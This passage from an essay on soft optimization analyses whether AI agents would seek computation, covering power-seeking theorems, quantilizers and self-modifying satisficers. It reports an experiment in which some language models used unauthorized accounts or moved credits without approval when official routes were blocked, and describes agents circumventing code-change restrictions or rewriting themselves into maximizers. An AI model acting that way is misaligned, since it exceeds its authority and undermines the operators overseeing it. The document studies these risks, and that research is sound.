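The whole-course penalty slows the agent down here but doesn't stop it, because the base policy alone would make the purchase a third of the time. To keep the purchase rare, the designers have to make it rare under the base policy over the entire course. If the base policy had only a 0.001 chance of ever buying, the whole-course agent's chance would stay at 0.7% however many opportunities it had. With 407 opportunities, the base policy's chance of buying would have to be about 1 in 400,000 each time.

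Planning over a whole course can also make a purchase more likely, since computation tends to bring a loss now and gains later. Suppose the agent has one chance to buy, at a price of 1, and buying adds 0.05 to each of its next 100 decisions. At β = 2, an agent that scores each step by its immediate result counts only the loss and buys with a probability of 0.01%. An agent that plans over the whole course counts a net gain of 4 and buys with a probability of 75%.

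### The agent's incentive and the designers'

An agent's β can also rise because its designers raise it. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as external to the agent. It defines the designer's problem, and the agent's program need not represent it. Their example is a machine that reads the address on each letter and sorts it before the next one arrives. In their simulations, when letters arrived at six per minute, running several neural networks in the best order gave about 7% more utility than the best single network, with no extra hardware. A postal service would have reason to use that program, and to buy a faster chip if the chip sorted more mail, even though the sorting machine has no incentive to acquire either.

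Developers keep giving their systems more computation, but that is not evidence that the systems would seek it themselves. Designers can also raise β even if the agent's base policy gives zero probability to buying more computation, so the agent's softness does not protect against them.

The designers and the agent may also disagree about when to stop. In the three-plan example, the average true value peaks at 0.27 when β is about 1.9. By β = 3 it has fallen slightly below zero, while the average proxy score has risen to 0.85. Designers who can measure true value have reason to stop near 1.9, but the agent gains from going further. Designers who see only the proxy score would also keep going, even if the agent could not reason about computation.

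## Whether capable agents would seek computation

An agent that would gain from a higher β still has to be able to get more computation, and the gain has to exceed what the agent would spend and risk to get it. Several researchers have argued that agents with almost any goal would want more resources, including computation.

### Resources that serve most goals

In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) argued that systems able to improve themselves would develop four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. Computation is a resource, and it also serves creativity. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, an AI's need for new ideas would lead it to acquire computing power for raw search and to look for better search algorithms. In the free-energy model, more computing power corresponds to a lower information price,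 and a better algorithm corresponds to a more efficient search method.

Bostrom (2012) defended two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent of almost any intelligence can have almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because these help achieve nearly any final goal. A summary from the technology-ethics organization IEET lists cognitive enhancement as one of these intermediate goals.

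*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) recounts an extreme example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. He imagined an agent tasked with proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The agent turns the planet and everyone on it into computing hardware, although its goal does not mention hardware.

Omohundro also doubted that designers could prevent self-improvement. In a talk from Self-Aware Systems, *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he imagined a system that feels nauseous whenever it thinks about changing its own code. It might build a second system without this aversion, or add a new layer on top of its code and modify only that layer. The example assumes the agent treats its aversion as an obstacle. An agent that wanted to respect the purpose of the restriction would have no reason to look for a way around it.

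### The power-seeking theorems

Turner and colleagues gave the first formal theory of these tendencies. They model the world as a Markov decision process with a finite number of states. In each state the agent receives a reward and picks an action, which determines the probabilities of the next state. The agent discounts future rewards at a rate γ between 0 and 1, so a reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ of its value.

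They define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in s, and V* is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from s. The average is over many possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot change where it already is, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

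Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. A state from which the agent can either stay put or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. Adding options never lowers power here, but the gains soon become small. With nine such options the power is 0.9, and going from 99 to 100 adds only about 0.0001.

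The theorems compare an agent's actions by shuffling which states get which rewards. Suppose one action gives the agent all the possibilities that a second action does, apart from a relabelling of states, and some extra ones. Provided that no other action leads to the same states, at least as many shufflings favor the first action as favor the second. Since an agent can do nothing after a shutdown, agents that maximize long-run average reward tend to avoid being shut down.

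None of these theorems is about acquiring computers. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents with γ near 1 would accumulate resources at the expense of others. To apply their results to computation, one would have to show that an agent with a larger computer can still do everything it could before. This seems plausible if the computer is free and the agent can leave it idle. But if the agent has to spend its savings or lose its operators' trust to get the computer, it gives up some possibilities to gain others, and the theorems may not apply.

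### Agents that are not exact maximizers

Those results don't cover a soft optimizer, because it doesn't follow an optimal policy. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends them to any retargetable agent, meaning one that can be redirected from one kind of outcome to another by changing its utility function. If the larger set of outcomes contains n copies of the smaller one, at least n times as many shufflings of the utility function lead the agent to favor the larger set as lead it to favor the smaller.

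They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. The game can end with a ghost killing the player, or the player can survive and reach a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three endings. A maximizer survives under four of them and lets the ghost kill it under the other two.

Turner and Tadepalli prove the same tendency for Boltzmann-rational agents at every positive temperature. These agents choose according to the free-energy formula with a uniform base policy. The proof also covers agents that pick the best of several random draws, satisficers, and agents that minimize utility. In the Pac-Man example, a satisficer that accepts any ending worth at least 3 favors survival under two of the six assignments and is indifferent under the other four.

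The proposition also covers quantilizers, which rank their options by utility and pick at random from the top fraction q of their base policy. But the proof assumes the base policy gives every option the same probability, whereas designers who want a soft agent would probably choose one that makes dangerous options rare.

Suppose the ghost stands for a plan that uses the agent's current computer, and the two fruits stand for plans that need a larger one. The table gives the chance that a free-energy agent picks one of the fruits, averaged over the six ways of assigning the utilities.

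| β | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy gives each plan the same probability | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Base policy gives each larger-computer plan 1% | 2% | 4% | 33% | 53% | 67% |

With a uniform base policy, the average is two thirds at every β, because two of the three plans need a larger computer. An agent that picks at random shows the tendency as much as a maximizer does. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect an agent to seek more computation as it optimizes harder.

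The second row does give such a reason. If larger-computer plans are rare under the base policy, they stay rare at a low β, but this effect disappears as β rises. A quantilizer with the same base policy and q = 0.5 would pick a larger-computer plan at most 4% of the time, whatever the utilities, because it can at most double any plan's base probability.

An agent also has to be competent enough to reach the larger set of outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an early learning algorithm, DQN, never left the first room, so no change of reward could send it to the other rooms. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, explores much more of the game, so a change of reward probably can redirect it. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be easier to retarget, and thus more prone to seek power.

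### What the critics accept

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in instrumental convergence but questions how much it can predict. Tarsney drops the discounted rewards and considers any agent that maximizes expected utility over a finite set of final outcomes. In each situation, the agent can choose from a set of lotteries (probability distributions over those outcomes), and a more powerful situation offers a larger set.

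Suppose a resource expands the set of lotteries available to an agent in every direction, so that from any lottery it had before, the agent can now move a little probability from any outcome to any other. Tarsney proves that every such agent strictly prefers to have the resource, unless it values all outcomes equally. The agent would even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get the resource. Tarsney names computing power as a possible example, along with money and energy, but admits that this involves considerable idealization, since most real choices open some possibilities and close others.

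When the options involve such trade-offs, the agent's choice depends on its goals. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown. In a ten-outcome version of the proof's example, an agent can choose between the ability to rule out any one outcome and the ability to raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%. Either way, the other nine outcomes are equally likely.

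An agent that values nine of the outcomes at 1 and the last at 0 prefers the first ability, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 0.92. An agent that values only one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 prefers the second, which gives it 0.25 instead of 0.11. Extra search seems more like the second ability because it helps an agent find rare plans that score well, so an agent that values nearly every outcome highly benefits less from it.

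Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to be most predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because an agent with almost any goal would want to be able to bring about almost any outcome. It may predict little in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options.

### What the critics reject

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims. The weakest is that some things, such as power, would help agents with many different goals. A stronger one is that many agents would pursue those things. The strongest is that they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish the strongest claim.

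The argument about computation needs only the second claim, and only for one resource. An agent can raise its β by renting a few more servers, without disempowering anyone. But Thorstad also questions whether the second claim follows from the first. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, yet Thorstad would not rob a bank even if certain of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. An agent's utility function could likewise penalize some ways of getting computation.

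Whether such a scruple deters the agent depends on how the utility function weighs it. In the three-plan example, raising β from 2 to 10 increases the agent's free energy by about 1.05 per decision. A fixed penalty of 100 for stealing the hardware would deter an agent that expected to make 50 more decisions but not one that expected to make 1,000. Deterring both would require a penalty that grows with the expected gain or a rule that excludes theft entirely.

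Thorstad raises three objections to the theorems of Turner and colleagues. One is that the theorems concern avoiding shutdown, and the step from there to accumulating resources is only a conjecture. This is a fair description of the paper, so the theorems support the claim that agents would seek computation only indirectly.

Another objection uses a hypothetical environment called Dreamland, in which designers replace the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. Because Dreamland has so many states, the theorems imply that most reward functions favor entering it. If real agents would enter it, designers could easily make them harmless. If they would instead recognize Dreamland as another kind of shutdown, then counting states is a poor guide to their behavior. Counting has the same weakness when applied to hardware, because a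 larger computer can be in far more internal states than a small one, but few sensible goals distinguish among those states.

Thorstad also objects that shuffled utility functions reveal little about a particular agent. A person might value helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a robber, but that doesn't show the person could easily have become one. The same is true of a carefully trained agent.

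This last objection is the most damaging to the theorems, but it doesn't affect the incentive in the free-energy model. That incentive depends only on the agent's own scores, not on other utility functions. Whether the agent would act on it depends on what the agent would have to give up and do to get the computation.

### When more computation is not worth seeking

A short horizon weakens the incentive to seek computation. In one example from Turner and colleagues, with random and independent rewards, an agent with γ = 0 is no more likely to prefer the branch with more options, because only the next state affects its choice. More computation usually brings a net gain only over time. If moving from β = 2 to β = 10 lowers reward by 5 once and raises it by 1.05 at each later decision, the agent needs at least five more decisions to benefit. If it expects to go on indefinitely but discounts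 the future, the upgrade is worth 1.05 × γ/(1 − γ), which exceeds 5 only when γ is above about 0.83.

An agent may also have solved its task already. Once Minsky's agent has found and checked a proof, more computation doesn't advance its goal, though an agent that doubted its own checking might want more. In the three-plan example, raising β beyond 10 would reduce the penalty on deliberation but would hardly change what the agent picks. An agent with an open-ended goal, such as making as much money as possible, may never reach this point.

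The incentive to seek computation also depends on the risk of being shut down. Suppose that an attempt to get more computation either raises β from 2 to 10 or leads the operators to shut the agent down, which it values at 0 per decision. Ignoring the price of computation, the attempt is worthwhile if the chance of shutdown is below 80%. An agent that starts at β = 5 has more to lose, so its limit is about 45%. If the agent instead values shutdown at −5 per decision, the limit at β = 2 falls to 17%. Oversight can therefore remove the incentive, but only if the agent expects the operators to notice and act.

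The last condition is a bottleneck other than computation. Omohundro argues that self-improving systems use a single microeconomic principle to allocate both physical and computational resources. Under the usual economic rule, an agent spends each unit of money where it adds the most utility, which may be on data, laboratory equipment or someone's permission. If a project takes 100 hours and the agent spends 90 of them waiting for an experiment, an infinitely fast processor would save it only 10.

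### An experiment with language-model agents

Language models can already acquire computing resources in some tests. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) cites earlier benchmarks in which models obtained resources and deployed computing when their prompts or tools encouraged it. Its own experiment tested whether models would take similar steps without encouragement, and usually against instructions.

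Researchers gave ten language models seven office-style tasks in a simulated computer environment. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, the model had to submit a training job for graphics processors (GPUs) before a deadline, and could jump the queue by using a higher-priority account it had no right to use. In another, a team was running out of cloud-computing credits, and the model could move credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Every model did each task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%.

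| Condition | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| Baseline with monitoring | 6 |
| Vague rules about the shortcut | 14 |
| Critical stakes | 4 |
| Critical stakes with existential framing | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

Blocking the official route had the largest effect, raising the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the baseline. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. Where the rules allowed the shortcut, the models took it 17 times when it helped with the task and once when it didn't, so usefulness affected their choices. The 5.1% figure includes these 18 permitted cases, so it overstates how often the models broke a rule.

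The behavior was also concentrated in a few models and tasks. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut. Three tasks, including the cloud-budget task, produced 73 cases. The other four, including the GPU task, produced 13 cases in 960 runs. Even if all 13 came from the GPU task, the rate there would be about 5%.

In one cloud-budget run with the official route blocked, the model GLM-5.1 was still 500 credits short after trying the approved steps. It transferred the credits from another team and noted that the finance department could sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the same shortfall and left the task unfinished. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that most models that took a shortcut had tried the official route first.

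In a follow-up with the two Gemini models and the three tasks with the most shortcuts, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. A reminder of the rules, a specific prohibition in the prompt, and an approved way to report the problem each reduced this to 4 of 18. Nine of the 12 remaining cases came from the cloud-budget task.

The experiment suggests that some agents will take computing resources when a task requires them and the permitted route fails. It didn't test whether agents seek computation to improve their own deliberation. The GPUs and cloud credits would have gone to a user's training job and a team's cloud service. They wouldn't have helped the models think longer or search more widely, because the models ran on their providers' servers, outside the simulated environment.

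The results don't measure β either. In the free-energy formula, making an option more useful by ΔU multiplies its odds by e^(βΔU). Usefulness raised the odds of a permitted shortcut from 1:209 to 17:193, a factor of about 18, which implies βΔU is about 2.9. That could mean β = 2.9 and a gain of 1, or β = 29 and a gain of 0.1, because the experiment didn't measure the gain independently. The estimate also pools ten quite different models, and one more shortcut in the useless condition would have halved the factor of 18.

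## Softness that comes from distrusting the proxy

So far, we have discussed the gains from computation for an agent that takes its proxy scores at face value. An agent that doubts them may not benefit from a higher β. But doubt alone does not make an agent soft, because it can average over the possibilities and maximize the average.

### Averaging over utility functions

Suppose the agent in the three-plan example suspects that the plans scoring 2 are flawed. It believes their true value is −5 with probability w and 2 with probability 1 − w, which gives them an expected value of 2 − 7w. Since a good plan is worth 1, the agent prefers a suspect plan whenever w is below 1/7, or about 14%. Its choice switches completely at that threshold, so it picks a suspect plan every time at w = 10% and a good plan every time at w = 20%.

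The same thing happens with any set of utility functions, because their average is itself a utility function. Ortega and Lee note that expected utility is linear in the choice probabilities, so some single option always does at least as well as any mixture. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* adds that a mixture can be optimal only if every option in it is optimal. An agent that averages therefore has no reason to randomize, except to break ties. If it is still soft, that must be because search uses computation, and it has the same kind of incentive to acquire computation as an agent with no doubts about its utility function.

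Averaging works well if the agent's probabilities are right. The *AISC team report*, from the 2023 AI Safety Camp, considers a proxy that equals the true value plus a random error averaging zero. The plan with the highest proxy score tends to have a positive error, so its true value tends to be lower than its score. This is one form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people optimize for it. An agent that knows how the errors are distributed can calculate the expected true value for each proxy score and maximize that instead. On average, the plan it picks is then as good as it expected.

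Correcting a proxy score for its likely error can change which option ranks higher. In one of the team's examples, the error is usually close to −1, 0 or 1. If true values lie between −0.5 and 0.5, a proxy score of 0.4 probably means a true value near 0.4, but a score of 0.6 probably means a true value near −0.4 and an error near 1. An agent that knows this prefers the option with the lower score, without randomizing.

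### When the probabilities are wrong

Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, retracts an earlier claim that this kind of reasoning defeats Goodhart's law. A weighted average of imperfect proxies is another imperfect proxy. It may be closer to the truth, but Demski sees no reason to expect it to survive unlimited optimization. The *AISC team report* reaches a similar conclusion. The agent maximizes its own estimate of the expected true value, which is only a proxy for the correct expectation, so Goodhart's law applies to that estimate too. If the agent in the example puts w at 10% when the suspect plans are certainly flawed, it gets −5 every time, and more computation only helps it find those plans more reliably.

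Bayesian guarantees usually assume realizability, the condition that one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly true. Demski doubts this, since the world is far more complicated than any probability distribution an agent inside it could use. Calibration, or having no systematic tendency to over- or underestimate, helps more. An agent that has seen many of its estimates turn out too high can lower the next one. But calibration comes from experience, and agents have little experience of extreme options. An agent that drew 100 plans from the base policy in the example would have a 90% chance of seeing no flawed plan.

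Designers could spread probability over many candidate utility functions so that the true one gets some weight. Demski argues that a weight below one half guarantees nothing in the worst case. Suppose the true function has a weight of 0.4, the other candidates share the remaining 0.6, and all values run from 0 to 1. A plan that scores 1 on every other candidate and 0 on the true function has a weighted average of 0.6. It beats a plan that scores 1 on the true function and 0 on the others, which averages 0.4.

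Stuart Armstrong, whose proposal Demski was criticizing, replied that the losses would be smaller if the true function falls steeply whenever something important runs low. Demski agreed that extra assumptions could help, and suggested that rival functions learned from the same data would probably overlap a lot. Neither showed that this overlap would be large enough.

### Planning for the worst case

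In the discussion of the essay, Demski imagines an agent that gives equal probability to a utility function that counts paperclips and one that counts staples. Suppose a full run of paperclips is worth 1 by the first function, a full run of staples is worth 0.9 by the second, and the agent can make only one of them. Averaged over the two functions, paperclips are worth 0.5 and staples 0.45, so the agent always makes paperclips, which are worth nothing if the staple function is the true one.

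A worst-case agent judges each way of choosing by whichever function gives it the lower expected value, without assigning probabilities to the two functions. Always making paperclips scores 0 by this standard. If the agent makes paperclips with a probability of 47% and staples with a probability of 53%, its expected value is 0.47 under either function, which is the most it can guarantee. This gives the agent a reason to randomize that doesn't depend on how much computation thinking takes.

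Some less pessimistic rules have a similar effect. An agent that maximized the geometric mean of the two expected values would make each product half the time. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* proves that this rule is also equivalent to worst-case reasoning over some set of utility functions, but does not identify the set.

### A bound on the average error

How a worst-case agent behaves depends on which utility functions it guards against. Suppose the designers know only that the proxy is accurate on average over the base policy:

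Σ p₀(x) |U(x) − V(x)| ≤ ε

In the three-plan example, the proxy is wrong only about flawed plans. It overrates them by 7, and they make up 0.1% of the base policy, so the average error is 0.007.

Now imagine an adversary who picks the worst V that the bound allows. Lowering the value of plan x by d uses up p₀(x)d of the adversary's budget ε and costs the agent p(x)d. Each unit of budget therefore does p(x)/p₀(x) of damage. The adversary spends the whole budget on the plan whose probability the agent has raised by the largest factor, which leaves the agent with

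E[U] − ε × max p(x)/p₀(x)

The agent can protect itself by never making any plan more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base policy. The best policy within that limit multiplies the probabilities of the top-scoring plans by 1/q until they add up to one, and drops all other plans. An agent that follows this policy is a quantilizer, which samples from the top fraction q of the base policy.

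Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) introduced quantilizers in a paper that MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015). The abstract gives the example of a maximizer told to make money on the stock market, whose goal would give it no reason to avoid accidentally causing a crash. Taylor proved that a quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of the base policy.

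In the three-plan example, q = 0.1 gives the best guarantee. The agent then chooses like the satisficer that accepts the first plan that isn't ordinary, so 1% of its plans are flawed and its average proxy score is 1.01. The adversary can subtract at most 0.007 × 10 = 0.07, which leaves 0.94. The agent's actual average true value is also 0.94, because the proxy's real errors do as much damage as the bound allows.

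The best q is 0.1 for any ε between 0.001 and 0.101. If ε is lower, the agent trusts the proxy enough to pick a flawed plan every time. If ε is higher, it stays at its base policy.

The Ball Theorem in *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* covers other ways of measuring the error. If the designers bound the root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight, the agent ignores plans that score below some cutoff and raises the probability of the others in proportion to how far they exceed it. If the designers bound only the largest error on any plan, the agent maximizes, because the adversary can lower every plan's value by the same amount and spreading probability across plans gives no protection.

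| Error bounded | Size in the example | Good plans | Flawed plans | Guaranteed true value | Actual true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.007 | 99% | 1% | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Root mean square | 0.22 | 97.6% | 2.4% | 0.32 | 0.85 |
| Largest | 7 | 0% | 100% | −5 | −5 |

All three bounds hold for the same proxy, but one of them leads to maximization. *Infrafunctions Proofs* derives the adversary's damage rigorously but argues for the agent's best response only at "a physics level of rigor". That response is easy to check directly when there are three kinds of plan.

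### When quantilizing is not the best response

The bound on average error also limits how far the proxy can underrate a plan. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) studies a weaker condition, under which hidden gains on some plans can offset hidden losses on others. Quantilizing still gives the best guarantee if hidden gains have a ceiling. Without a ceiling, an adversary can give enormous hidden value to plans that the quantilizer never picks, offsetting enormous losses on the plans it does pick. The best guarantee then comes from copying the base policy or, if the possible losses are small enough, from maximizing.

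Carey also compared quantilizers with imitators and maximizers in three simulated tasks. In one, the proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, while its true performance depended on how far it traveled and how long it stayed up. In all three tasks, the maximizers got high proxy scores but performed worse than the quantilizers.

Quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat the imitator in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including a pinball game that was the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. Carey's quantilizers learned from 380 to 3,835 demonstrations per task, so they only approximated the ideal rule. The results support quantilizing as protection against a bad proxy, but they are weak evidence that it improves on imitation.

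### An adversary who pays a penalty

The free-energy formula corresponds to the imaginary adversary of Ortega and Lee, who has no fixed budget but pays a penalty that grows exponentially with the cost C(x) subtracted from a plan's score. The agent chooses p to maximize

min over C of Σ p(x)[U(x) − C(x)] + Σ p₀(x) exp(βC(x))

The adversary keeps raising the cost of each plan until a little more damage would add as much to the penalty as it takes from the agent. Apart from a constant that is the same for every plan, this gives

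C(x) = (1/β) log( p(x)/p₀(x) )

The average of this penalty under p is (1/β) KL(p‖p₀), the same as the penalty in the free-energy formula, so the agent makes the same choices as one that maximizes free energy. Brekelmans and colleagues interpret the same expression as the cut in reward that a policy can withstand for each action.

At β = 2 in the three-plan example, the adversary subtracts 1.74 from flawed plans and 0.74 from good ones, and adds 0.26 to ordinary ones. Every plan ends up with a net score of 0.26, the agent's free energy. Ortega and Lee prove that the net scores are always equal at the solution. They compare this to a Nash equilibrium, a state of a game in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Players who randomize in such an equilibrium also leave each other indifferent between options.

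*Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* leaves open what kind of uncertainty about utility would make an agent choose by this exponential rule, though Ortega and Lee had already given one answer in 2014.

Both adversaries punish an agent for concentrating on rare plans, because they can take more points off a plan that the base policy seldom picks. They differ in how fast the damage grows. Suppose the agent always picks a flawed plan, which makes flawed plans a thousand times as likely as under the base policy. The adversary with an error budget of 0.007 takes 7 points off them, as much as the proxy's real error. The adversary with an exponential penalty takes off only 3.5 points at β = 2, because its damage grows with the logarithm of the increase in probability. The KL form therefore gives less protection against plans that are very rare and very bad.

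### True value as β rises

The effect of β on true value follows a rule much like the one for the proxy score:

dE[V]/dβ = Cov(U, V)

Here Cov(U, V) is the covariance of the proxy and the true value under the agent's current choice probabilities. Raising β helps the designers as long as, among the plans the agent is likely to pick, those with higher proxy scores tend to have higher true value. In the example, this stops being true at the peak near β = 1.9.

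| β | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flawed plan | 0.1% | 0.6% | 3% | 12% | 59% | 99.6% |
| Average true value | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.27 | −0.01 | −2.5 | −5.0 |

Even at its peak of 0.27, the free-energy agent does much worse than the quantilizer, which gets 0.94. The free-energy agent has to raise β to move away from ordinary plans, and every increase also raises the odds of flawed plans relative to good ones. The quantilizer drops ordinary plans and raises the probabilities of good and flawed plans by the same factor. The comparison favors the quantilizer, though, because the top tenth of the base policy happens to contain all the good plans and no ordinary ones.

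These calculations don't include the price of computation, so designers who chose β = 1.9 have no reason to raise it when processors get cheaper. Even if computation were free, raising β from 1.9 to 5 would lower the average true value by 2.8.

The same is true of the quantilizer, whose q depends on ε. Once it has drawn a plan from the top tenth of the base policy, it has no use for another draw. A faster processor only lets the quantilizer finish sooner, unless it can use the extra computation to learn more about V.

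### Measuring how far to trust the proxy

Only someone who knew V could work out that 1.9 is the best β. Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, has proposed a way to set q without knowing V everywhere. The designers collect plans from the base policy along with people's judgments of their value. They train the proxy on some of these and test it on the rest. They then use standard statistics to calculate a generalization bound, an upper limit on the proxy's average error that holds with high probability, and set q from it. The agent may optimize harder only when the measurements show that its proxy is more reliable. Demski finds the same property appealing in quantilizers.

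In Gillen's main version, the agent has a probability distribution over utility functions, and the bound limits how badly this distribution predicts the true values. The best policy then sometimes differs from a quantilizer by avoiding the very highest-scoring plans, because their estimates are too noisy. If the bound instead limits the average distance between the proxy and the true value, the best policy is a quantilizer.

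In the three-plan example, suppose the designers know that the proxy is never wrong by more than 7, and they find no errors when they check plans from the base policy. After 100 clean checks, they can be 95% confident only that the average error is below 0.21, so the agent should stay at its base policy. After 1,000, the limit is 0.021, which justifies q = 0.1. It would take about 21,000 clean checks in a row to justify picking flawed plans every time. Since one plan in a thousand is flawed, the chance of a clean run that long is less than one in a billion.

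The method works here because the designers know the largest possible error. If they didn't know it, checks that found no errors would prove little about the average error, since one plan in a billion could be wrong by a trillion.

In a comment on *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, Gillen argues that getting a tight bound is the hard part. A simple base policy may not separate plans that build a new optimizer from other plans, so optimizer-building plans could make up most of the top-scoring fraction. Another difficulty from that discussion is that measuring a base policy's safety may require running it many times, including its most dangerous behaviors. Human judges could rate written plans without carrying them out, but then the bound would apply to the judges' ratings, which may be wrong about V.

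### Choosing the adversary

An adversary that justifies a given kind of softness is easy to find. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* proves that, under a mild continuity condition, any concave way of scoring policies is equivalent to worst-case reasoning over some set of utility functions. Ortega and Lee show how to work out the adversary for several common penalties, including one from modern portfolio theory, in which an investor accepts lower returns for less risk. Even an agent that is soft only to save computation has a matching adversary, although nobody designed the agent to distrust its proxy. So the existence of an adversary isn't evidence that an agent's softness protects against the actual errors in its proxy.

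That depends on whether the set includes the true utility function, and designers usually choose the set by hand. In the example, if they choose an ε of 0.0005 when the average error is 0.007, the agent picks a flawed plan every time. It expects a true value of at least 1.5 and gets −5. Worst-case reasoning can therefore fail because of a bad assumption, just as averaging can.

Neither method clearly tolerates more error here. The designers could underestimate ε almost sevenfold without changing the quantilizer's choices. An averaging agent also has a sevenfold margin, since it chooses good plans for any w above 1/7. It then gets a true value of 1, slightly more than the quantilizer. But the averaging agent has to suspect the right plans, whereas the quantilizer needs only a limit on the average error.

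Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a reason why hand-picked sets may fail. When resources are limited, maximizing a proxy that leaves out some of the features that matter drives the omitted features to their lowest possible levels. In one example, true value is the sum of happiness and beauty, but the proxy measures only happiness. A maximizer that starts with 3 units of each ends up with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, so the total falls from 6 to 4.25. If it starts with 2 units of each, the total rises from 4 to 4.25, so maximizing an incomplete proxy doesn't always make things worse.

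Designers could have the agent do well on several proxies at once, but Neth points out that the set may still miss something nobody can measure. A worst-case agent whose utility functions all ignore beauty would still sacrifice it. A bound on average error avoids this mistake because it allows for any V that is close enough to the proxy over the base policy, whatever features V depends on. But somebody then has to measure V, and Neth says people use proxies because true value is often too hard to measure.

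Neth also considers "chill optimization", pursuing the proxy until true value starts to fall and then stopping. This requires knowing only whether things are getting better or worse. In the three-plan example, it would stop the agent near β = 1.9. Neth warns that the harm may appear late, and that true value may fall for reasons unrelated to the agent. Gillen's method has an advantage because the designers can judge plans from the base policy in advance, and most of those plans are ordinary. With chill optimization, they have to judge the agent's current behavior, which becomes less familiar as β rises.

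## Whether distrust-based softness survives self-modification

A faster processor gives an agent no reason to stop distrusting its proxy. But an agent that can rewrite its own code could turn itself into a maximizer, and whether it would depends on how it scores its possible successors. A decision method is *reflectively consistent* if an agent judging by that method would approve of keeping it, even if the agent would also approve of switching to others. It is *reflectively stable* if the agent would prefer keeping it to replacing it.

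### Satisficers and their successors

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that satisficers are not stable under self-modification. Armstrong's satisficer accepts any course of action whose expected utility reaches a threshold. If utility is the number of paperclips and the threshold is 9, a 90% chance of making ten is enough. A maximizer with the same utility function has at least as high an expected utility as the satisficer, unless others punish agents for being maximizers. So a satisficer with a strategy that reaches the threshold can also reach it by turning itself into a maximizer. For an agent that can easily rewrite itself, this may be easier than following a complicated strategy.

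In the three-plan example, suppose a satisficer wants an expected proxy score of at least 1. It gets 1.01 by accepting the first plan that isn't ordinary, and a maximizer would get 2. Both scores meet the target, so the satisficer has no reason to prefer staying as it is to becoming a maximizer, even though the change would lower the average true value from 0.94 to −5. *Mild optimization* concludes that satisficing is reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable.

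Several readers of Armstrong's post asked why a satisficer already above its threshold would change. It wouldn't need to, but one reader described a satisficer that would. Sally, who has a threshold of 9, is about to appear on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she gets 10 if she refuses. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected utility before the toss is 8.5, below her threshold. A maximizer would hold out for 10 and expect 9. Sally therefore has to become a maximizer to reach her threshold, so in her case satisficing isn't even reflectively consistent.

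She can avoid rewriting herself by choosing a complete strategy before the toss and sticking to it. The strategy "refuse the 9" meets the threshold, so she adopts it and behaves as a maximizer would. She can still choose freely whenever several complete strategies meet the threshold.

Another reader objected that satisfaction belongs inside the utility function. If Sally's utility stops rising at 9 paperclips, she expects 8.5 either way and gains nothing by changing. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximizer with a bounded utility function. Such a bound doesn't make an agent mild. *Mild optimization* describes an agent whose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. This agent still prefers a 99.99% chance of a pink car to a 99.9% chance and could spend enormous resources on the difference.

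### A satisficer with two bounds

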